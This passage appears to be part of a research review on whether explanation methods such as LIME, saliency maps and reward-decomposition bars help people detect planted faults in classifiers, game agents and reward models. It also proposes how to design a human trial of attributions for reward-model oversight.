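Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

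Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and found that the number mentioning snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. At least 13 students therefore mentioned this only after seeing the explanations, which is good evidence that LIME helped them find the fault.

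The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen students already distrusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and they could have suspected the snow from either of its mistakes. The study also had no sound classifier, so a student who became more suspicious for any reason counted as a success. Nor did it have a group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so it is impossible to know how much of the change came from the second look.

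In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two text classifiers that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had 94.0 per cent accuracy on held-out posts but 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on features such as header information and authors' names. The other, trained on cleaned data, had 88.6 per cent accuracy on the held-out posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

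The participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with no special knowledge of machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts side by side, and each explanation had at most six words. Each of the four conditions had 100 people, and people were good at identifying the better classifier in all of them. They did best with LIME when a program chose a varied set of posts, and worse when it chose the posts at random.

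The workers' task was close to an overseer's, since a wrong reward model can also have excellent test accuracy, but it was easier in two respects. The workers knew that one classifier was better than the other, while an overseer may have only one model. The fault was also easy to recognize, because anyone can see that an email header has nothing to do with religion.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) planted a fault in game-playing agents. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen to encode the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make. One agent learned to imitate the expert with these hints available. A control agent learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching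 them play.

They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
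| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18, but 13 students still didn't pick the sound agent. After seeing the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels when asked what the faulty agent mainly used to make its decisions. Only 18 chose the sound agent, so at least three students noticed the hints but didn't conclude that the agent relying on them was less robust. A trial should therefore record separately whether people notice a feature and whether they recognise it as a fault.

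These students also had help that an overseer might not have. They could guess from the question that the agents differed, and the hints were at the top of the screen, away from the ball and the paddle, so a bright spot there would look odd to anyone who knew the game. As in the wolf study, the same people answered twice, and no control group saw the plain videos both times. The survey also used only one pair of agents, so the result may depend on how noticeable this fault was.

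The researchers' own use of the maps came closer to detecting a wrong reward. Their agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps suggested that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they found that it had no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps of the agents helped these experts find something missing from the reward, but they were already looking for a problem because the agents had failed.

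### Visible faults that people did not reject

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, showed people a sound model as well as several faulty ones, which makes it possible to tell whether they could recognise faulty models or were just suspicious of every model. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs, the model's breed predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

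One of the faulty models had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The table compares its ratings with those of the sound model.

| Attribution method | Sound model: median (mean) | Model trained on the backgrounds: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
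| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

When shown plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input, people rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower on average than the sound one. This is better than one would expect from the conclusion in the paper's abstract that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. But the results depended heavily on the method, and with integrated gradients people rated the faulty model slightly higher on average than the sound one.

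For every method, most people said the faulty model's map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method may reveal a spurious feature without leading people to reliable decisions.

People rejected the other faulty models much more firmly, including one trained on random labels and one with a randomly reset top layer. They did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom mentioned the maps. The researchers suspect this was partly because people can often recognise a dog's breed themselves. An overseer of a reward model usually can't check a single score this way, so they may pay more attention to the maps than these testers did, or they may just have less evidence to judge by.

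The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed. A tester might also have become suspicious after noticing that every beagle stood in a canyon.

### Known faults, unknown faults and false alarms

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing control group and tested whether explanations help people who don't know which spurious feature to look for. In the earlier experiments, researchers had usually known which one to look for.

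They used three classifiers, which estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. They inserted a spurious signal into the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

Inserting a signal doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, so the researchers checked. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. The spurious score was the share of these images that the model then switched to the class associated with the signal. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

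They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their three measures for SmoothGrad, listing results for hands, knees and dogs in that order.

| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
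| Known fault | Faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | high | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 |
| Unknown fault | Faulty and sound models' maps of an image without the signal | low | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.33 |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound models' maps of an image with the signal | low | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.56 |

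The maps located the tag fairly well when the image contained it, and they did about as well with stripes. They did poorly on the blur, which has no outline to highlight. A reward model's preference for long answers may be more like the blur than the tag.

The second row simulates an overseer who doesn't know about the signal and happens to inspect images without it. Its low values mean that the faulty model's maps differ from the sound model's. This difference is of little help to an overseer, because seeing it requires a verified sound model, and an overseer who had one would not need to inspect the doubtful model. Two sound models with different random starting points may also produce different maps, so a difference doesn't by itself indicate a fault.

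*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch in the training images and then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A GradCAM map of that sheep couldn't reveal the cause because the patch wasn't in the picture. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

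False alarms may be the more serious weakness. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the sound model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map of the fault. With SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.53 for the sound model and 0.66 for the model that used the tag on hands, 0.48 and 0.49 on knees, and 0.73 and 0.76 on dogs. On knees and dogs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it.

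### The study with 200 people

These measures describe the maps, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one group that the models might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study.

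A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The others added SmoothGrad maps, concept scores or influential training images. A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as a tag. The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
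| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions were as willing to recommend the faulty model as the sound one, and after a warning they preferred the faulty one. Among people shown SmoothGrad, the faulty model's median rating was 3, one point lower than the sound model's, with or without the warning. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, at least half of these ratings of the faulty model were neutral or favourable. For the faulty model, the difference between SmoothGrad and predictions alone was statistically significant only without the warning.

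The maps therefore seem to have had some effect, but too little to make people reject the faulty model. An overseer who approves every model rated 3 or higher would have approved it, but one who looks more closely at any model rated below 4 would have caught it.

People rejected the faulty model only when they had both concept scores and a warning. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that concept scores work when people already know about a visible signal. However, the warned group also rated the sound model one point lower with concept scores than with SmoothGrad. The gap between the sound and the faulty model was one point with both methods, so the faulty model's lower rating may partly reflect greater suspicion of every model. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

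### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations do contain information about unknown faults. They first objected to the similarity measures. In a toy task, they constructed ideal heat maps, which highlighted a spurious stripe when the model used it, and useless maps made of random noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-fault measure and 0.991 on the unknown-fault measure, while the noise maps scored 0.965 and 0.996. Someone who saw only these scores could easily miss that the noise maps were useless.

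As an alternative, they trained a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty. They used computer-generated pictures of simple shapes with one of three artefacts: a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

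With maps from integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was 72 to 83 per cent on a dataset of flat shapes and 99 to 100 per cent on a dataset of three-dimensional ones. It could even learn from images that lacked the artefact and belonged to unrelated classes, with an accuracy of 59 to 69 per cent for the flat shapes and at least 98 per cent for the three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the maps often contain evidence of a fault that people can't perceive.

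This is a good answer to the claim that maps contain no information about a fault when the image doesn't show it, but it doesn't answer the result with people. The second classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all relied on the same artefact as the faulty models in the test. An overseer has no such collection and may have only one model to examine. Cardozo and colleagues also didn't test any people, so their claim about what people can't see rests on their own inspection of the maps and on earlier studies.

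Their method suggests a way to help overseers. A developer could plant a fault in many small reward models, train a detector on the attribution maps, and use it to decide which real models people should examine first. The detector would have to recognise kinds of fault that weren't in its training data, which these experiments don't test. Training 200 reward models is feasible for a grid world, but it is expensive when each one is a large language model.

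### Newer evidence about false alarms

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a more basic problem with the maps. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

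Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 per cent of the time on similar photographs, but only 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on dog and cat photographs. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89 per cent on all three kinds of test photograph.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, assigned to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained more than 45 per cent of the variation, while the version the network had learned from explained at most 3 per cent. The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Someone using them to look for faults would have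 suspected the sound networks about as often as the faulty ones.

Clark and colleagues used absolute values, and signed maps might have distinguished the networks better, as they did in some of the sanity checks. Their five methods also didn't include LIME or plain gradients. Still, their result raises the possibility that LIME might have marked the snow in the wolf study for a sound classifier as well. The study can't rule this out, because the students never saw a sound classifier.

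Other recent work automates more of the search. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages saliency over recognisable parts of each image and lists the results in a table, which can reveal a spurious feature that appears in only a small fraction of images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes methods that compare a model's maps with those of a second model trained to predict the spurious feature, so someone has to identify the feature first.

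Another method groups similar maps and picks out unusual groups. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person must then decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or valid behaviour. Automation can reduce the number of maps people have to look through, but participants in the earlier studies found this decision difficult.

### How to run such a trial on reward models

A trial of attributions for reward models could combine the best parts of these studies. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a shared collection of misleading datasets and deliberately faulty models. Auditing games already test people who investigate language models by planting faults, and researchers can plant faults in reward models too. In Seaquest, leaving the score on the screen is enough to produce a reward model that relies on the score. For a language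 model's reward, researchers could train on comparisons in which the preferred answer nearly always has a confident tone. The trial should also include missing features and wrong signs, which the studies of classifiers didn't cover.

The researchers must then verify each fault. They could compute an equivalent of the spurious score by taking pairs of answers that the reward model ranks correctly, adding the planted feature to the worse answer, and counting how often the ranking reverses. This works only if the added feature doesn't improve the answer. They should also train an agent on each reward, since a reviewer who approves an odd reward that produces good behaviour hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

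The trial needs several faulty models of each type and several sound ones. Without sound models, a reviewer who rejects every model would get a perfect score. Reviewers should see the sound models on inputs that contain the suspicious feature, because Clark and colleagues found that maps are most misleading on those inputs. The faulty and sound models should otherwise be as similar as possible, with the same architecture and about the same test accuracy.

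Reviewers and anyone who talks to them during the trial shouldn't know which faults the researchers planted or how many models are faulty. Some reviewers could receive a general warning, as in the 2022 study. This would be realistic, because an overseer who has read about reward models that favour long answers has already had such a warning.

The most important comparison is with people who see everything except the attributions: the same inputs, the rewards, the test accuracy, and the behaviour of agents trained on the reward. If the comparison group saw only test accuracy, attributions could seem more helpful than they are, because test accuracy often stays high despite a spurious feature, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) also notes for classifiers. Both groups should have the same amount of time, and each person should be in only one group, so that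 improvement from a second look isn't mistaken for an effect of the attributions.

A third group could receive maps from a network with random weights, presented as if they were real. If these reviewers become just as suspicious of faulty models as reviewers with genuine maps, the suspicion doesn't come from information in the maps. A fourth group could receive a tool for altering inputs and rerunning the reward model, since an overseer with limited time could test the model directly instead of studying attributions.

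Reviewers should approve or reject each model and write down what they think is wrong with it. Independent evaluators who don't know which group a reviewer was in can then check whether the answer names the planted fault. Each group needs about 95 independent judgements of faulty models to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ratings of the same model aren't independent, because they may all depend on how obvious its fault is.

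The results should include the share of faulty models and the share of sound models that reviewers flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 reward models are faulty, and that reviewers flag 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 30 per cent of the sound ones. They would then flag 6 faulty models and 27 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 27 | 63 | 90 |
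| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

Only 6 of the 33 flags are right, or 18 per cent. In general, if p is the share of models that are wrong, d the share of wrong models that reviewers flag and f the share of sound models that they flag, then

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If half the models in a trial were faulty, 67 per cent of the same reviewers' flags would be right. Researchers often use equal numbers of faulty and sound models to get more judgements of faulty ones, but the 67 per cent would greatly overstate how far an overseer could trust a flag in practice. With 10 per cent of models faulty and 60 per cent of those detected, most flags would be right only if reviewers flagged fewer than 7 per cent of the sound models.

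Readers also need both figures for the comparison group. If people without attributions flagged 50 per cent of the wrong models and 25 per cent of the sound ones, 18 per cent of their flags would also be right. For every hundred models reviewed, the attributions would have helped reviewers find one more wrong model but also led them to raise four or five more false alarms.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If the overseer tests each flagged model with altered inputs, a false alarm leads to some extra testing. The 33 flagged models would include 6 of the wrong ones, compared with about 3 among 33 models chosen at random. The other 4 wrong models would be among the 67 that the reviewers approved, and developers would train agents on them.

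## What people learn from explanations of a reward function

As of October 2026, researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they planted a fault in a learned reward, showed people attributions of that reward and counted how many found the fault. Mahmud and colleagues used a simulated tester instead of people. Adebayo and colleagues studied people who had not been warned about spurious signals, but those people were judging image classifiers. In the closest experiments, researchers explained to people what an agent is rewarded for and then tested what those people had learned.

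Most of these experiments measured whether people could say what the reward favours or predict what the agent would do next. To detect a fault, a person must also compare the reward with the one people want. Someone could correctly report that a car earns points for passing close to pedestrians without considering whether it should. The results still matter because an overseer who misunderstands the reward is unlikely to make that comparison well.

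### Splitting the expected reward into bars

Two of the experiments used reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues adapted for explaining agents' choices in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). It applies when the developer has written the reward as a sum of named types, such as progress, comfort and safety. For each type c, the agent learns Q_c(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward of that type that will follow if it takes action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest sum over all types. A chart shows each Q_c as a bar, and the difference between two actions' bars shows how much each type contributes to the choice:

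Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

With ten or more reward types, the chart becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, plus the main disadvantages that make this set necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving on scores 5 higher than stopping on progress, 1 higher on dogs and 3 lower on pedestrians. The higher score on dogs is a fault, since driving towards a dog should lose points. But the advantage on progress is enough to outweigh the disadvantage on pedestrians, so the short explanation lists only those two, and an overseer would need the full chart to see the fault.

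Bars are easier to interpret than most attributions because each has a name and a sign, and all are in the same units. But the developer has to supply the reward types. A reward model that outputs a single number has no types to display unless its developers built it from separate scores. The bars also describe future reward under the agent's policy, so they depend on the agent's behavior as well as the reward function.

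### A flaw that eight people noticed

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested bars and saliency maps on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which surrounding object to attack. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars for six types of reward, and a fourth saw both maps and bars.

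To make the maps, the program changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded only the absolute change in each bar. Unlike the bars, the maps had no signs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing signs from the other differences between bars and maps.

The main measure was understanding, which the researchers scored from participants' descriptions, at the end of the session, of how the agent made decisions. Participants earned 25 points for each of four basic facts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score and attacks enemies rather than friends, and gained or lost small amounts for details. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, and the standard deviation within each group was about 31.

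Only people who saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the control group. This doesn't show that the combination works better than bars alone, and Anderson and colleagues' 2019 paper reports no test of that. The evidence is stronger for bars than for maps. The difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who didn't was significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not (p = 0.086).

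One result comes close to a count of detected faults. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and attacked its own side. Its learning method included the penalties for these attacks in its estimates, which stayed the same after the random actions stopped. The bars therefore showed large expected penalties for harming its own side even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that this learning method can produce misleading bars and propose another that estimates the value of the agent's final behaviour.

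All eight participants who described this flaw had seen the bars. About half of the 124 participants saw bars, so if the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be only about 0.3 per cent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the researchers coded the answers into 18 categories and then singled out four that differed between groups.

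About 13 per cent of participants (eight of roughly 60) mentioned the flaw in their final description. The true detection rate may be higher, since some people could have noticed the flaw without mentioning it. But the flaw was in the agent's estimates of future reward, and the reward function was correct. The study had no comparison agent without the flaw, so it didn't measure how often people report a flaw that isn't there.

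The explanations had no consistent effect on prediction. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to another and didn't improve over the session. At three decision points, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. But at the three points with an enemy tank on the map, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. None of the six reward types concerned enemy tanks, and the agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy. Many people without bars assumed that the agent would protect a friendly city from the tank. The lack of a reward type for tanks resembles a missing feature, and the bars seem to have helped some people realise that the agent's priorities weren't what they expected.

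### Identifying an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward-decomposition bars with a policy summary, a small selection of situations that shows how an agent behaves. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, kept 127 for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. They report that an earlier study added saliency maps to such summaries and found little benefit, partly because people had trouble interpreting the maps.

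Participants saw either randomly chosen situations or "important" ones, where the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward. Half of the groups saw these situations as short videos, and the other half as still images with bars. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants then said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

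The bars increased the share of correct answers in both games, however the researchers chose the situations. Choosing important situations helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding important situations to the bars made no significant difference overall, although it may have helped when two of the agent's priorities were close. The table gives the share of correct answers to two questions about close priorities. One is about the driving game, where the agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The other is about Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills.

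| What people saw | Driving: speed over lane changes | Ms. Pac-Man: ghosts over pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 18% | 12% |
| Important situations | 26% | 30% |
| Random situations with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important situations with bars | 55% | 31% |

Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man, no group did better than that on this question. People can apparently use bars to identify large differences in priority, but they could easily miss slightly wrong weights in a reward.

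In Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues decided what each agent preferred, and so which answers were correct, by watching it play and looking at its Q-values. The bars also display Q-values, which probably gave people who saw them an advantage. This method also means that the study measured understanding of the agent's priorities, which can differ from the reward function. One agent received 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many. An overseer who took the tallest bar to be the most valuable event would have misread this agent's reward.

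Another problem is that a single bar can show reward that the agent will never collect, although the sum of the bars does determine what the agent does, as Septon and colleagues say. They trained their agents with a method that updates each bar as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the same method in a small grid world with gold and treasure. The agent stopped next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its estimate for gold was calculated as if it could still go back for the gold.

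People's own ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. In Ms. Pac-Man, the two groups shown bars identified the priorities significantly better than the group shown only important situations, but average satisfaction in all three groups was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. In the driving game, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between the groups. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking overseers whether an explanation helps them.

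### Scoring how well people understand a reward

These studies used different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a common set of tests for linear rewards and planned an experiment to compare six kinds of explanation. Three describe the reward directly, by listing all the features and weights, showing only some of the features, or merging several features into one concept. The other three show behaviour, through complete runs, policy summaries or reward bars.

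They proposed four measures of understanding:

- People describe in their own words how the robot decides, and researchers extract the features and their order of importance.
- People pick the relevant features from a list and give them weights.
- People choose the run that the robot's reward ranks highest.
- People demonstrate what they think is the best run under the robot's reward.

The first two measures use the same score. Researchers list the features a person named and each comparison the person made between two features' weights, then make the same kind of list for the robot. The score is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Suppose the robot's reward uses three features, A, B and C, in descending order of weight. Its list has six items, the three features and the three comparisons between them. A person who mentions only A and B, and ranks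 them correctly, has three of the six items and scores 0.5.

This score can be perfect even when a person has the sign of a weight wrong. For example, a car's reward might have a weight of 3 on the distance travelled and −2 on the distance from the nearest pedestrian, so that the car gets more reward for driving close to people. Someone who believes the second weight is +2 would get full marks for naming both features and saying that the first weight is larger, but would miss the fault.

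The demonstration measure would probably expose the mistake, because the person would steer the car away from pedestrians and collect less of the robot's reward. The score is

1 − (R(best run) − R(person's run)) / R(best run)

This score is the person's total reward divided by the best possible total, so it works only when the best total is positive. If each step subtracts a point, the best run might get −10 and a poor one −20. The poor run would then score 2, higher than the best run's score of 1. Adding a constant to every run's reward also changes the scores, even though the runs keep the same ranking.

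All four measures compare a person's answers with the robot's reward, so a high score doesn't show that the person would notice if that reward differed from the intended one.

### Workload and the number of features

Sanneman and Shah's later comparison, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), varied the number of features in the reward. With more features, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Describing the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, but describing all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except direct description. For complex rewards, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

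However, an abstraction can hide the fault an overseer is looking for. Suppose the car's learned reward is −10 for driving on when a person is on the road, and dogs don't affect it. To simplify the explanation, a developer merges people and dogs into "living things on the road" and fits a weight to the training records. People and dogs always appear together in these records, so a weight of −10 fits perfectly. The overseer would read that the car avoids living things and approve it. If the developer instead fitted the weight to equal numbers of people alone and dogs alone, the weight would be −5. It would be off by 5 in every case, which would show that the concept doesn't match the reward. Overseers who use abstractions should therefore check how well the abstractions fit in situations outside the training data.

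Anderson and colleagues also measured workload in their 2018 sessions with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar burdens (*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). People who saw bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation. People who saw both explanations needed more extra time than maps and bars added separately, combined, at least if they looked at no more maps than the maps-only group did. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

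These participants had up to 24 bars to read at each decision point (six reward types for each of four possible targets), as well as the maps. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people request explanations when they need them. Sanneman and Tucker (2024) generated abstract explanations automatically with the information bottleneck, a technique that compresses a description while trying to keep the information that matters for a chosen purpose. They also tested how the complexity of an explanation relates to people's workload. Such methods could adjust the detail to the reader, but someone would still have to choose a purpose that keeps possible faults visible.

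### When the robot names the gap

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a program instead looks for features whose importance the demonstrations leave unclear, the robot names them, and a person gives further demonstrations. In the paper's example, someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. These demonstrations don't show whether the distance to the laptop is unimportant or the person just wasn't paying attention to it.

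They assume that people produce a run τ with probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i over the run, θᵢ is its weight in the intended reward, and βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to it. Because θᵢ and βᵢ appear only as a product, the data look the same whether the feature doesn't matter (θᵢ = 0) or the person neglected it (βᵢ = 0).

The program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated runs in which the demonstrator did or didn't attend to that feature. It may then ask about features that vary a lot. A language model can first remove features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. In simulations, demonstrations that targeted the features the program identified generally improved the learned reward faster than demonstrations that targeted random features.

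Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real Franka robot arm by hand. All participants knew the four objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it first carried out the task according to its current reward, so that the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers made sure that it always named the right feature, so the study tested whether people can use a correct hint but did not test whether the program can identify that feature itself.

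The main measure was reward recovery. The researchers trained a reward on the old and new demonstrations, selected the runs it ranked highest, and calculated how much the intended reward of these runs had changed. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test runs, naming the feature raised the intended reward by an average of 0.021. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour. The advantage of naming the feature over each alternative is statistically significant but small, at about 4 per cent of the range.

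Much of the gain came from how the program weighted the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the loss after naming the feature was 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the same weighting, they no longer differed significantly. But in practice, it is reasonable to assume that the person was attending to a feature only if the robot has named it.

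Workload was about the same in all conditions. Five participants preferred hearing the feature's name, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

The condition in which people watched the robot is the most relevant to detection. Participants saw behaviour produced by an incomplete reward and had to work out which of four known objectives the robot had failed to learn. Merker and colleagues report that participants frequently chose the wrong one. When the robot named the missing feature, nearly all participants reported emphasising it. This suggests that people may struggle to identify a missing objective by watching behaviour alone, even when given a short list of possibilities, but can focus on it once they know what it is.

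People who knew which feature the robot was uncertain about did not always know what to demonstrate. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as possible. Others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than in the other conditions. The standard deviation of this distance measure rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137, so the demonstrations partly pulled the learned reward in opposite directions. Like an attribution map without signs, the robot's message identified a feature but gave no direction. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

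A person looking for an error in an attribution map has to find it without the robot's questions. Those questions can make the search easier, but only for some kinds of fault, and an overseer would still have to notice the others some other way. The program treats low variation in a feature as a sign that the demonstrator attended to it, but a spurious feature can vary just as little as the intended one. If every demonstrator avoids the laptop by keeping to the left edge of the table, the distance from that edge will look like something they care about, and the robot won't ask about it. A feature that never changes in the demonstrations, like the lava that was absent from every training run in the grid world, would also look well specified.
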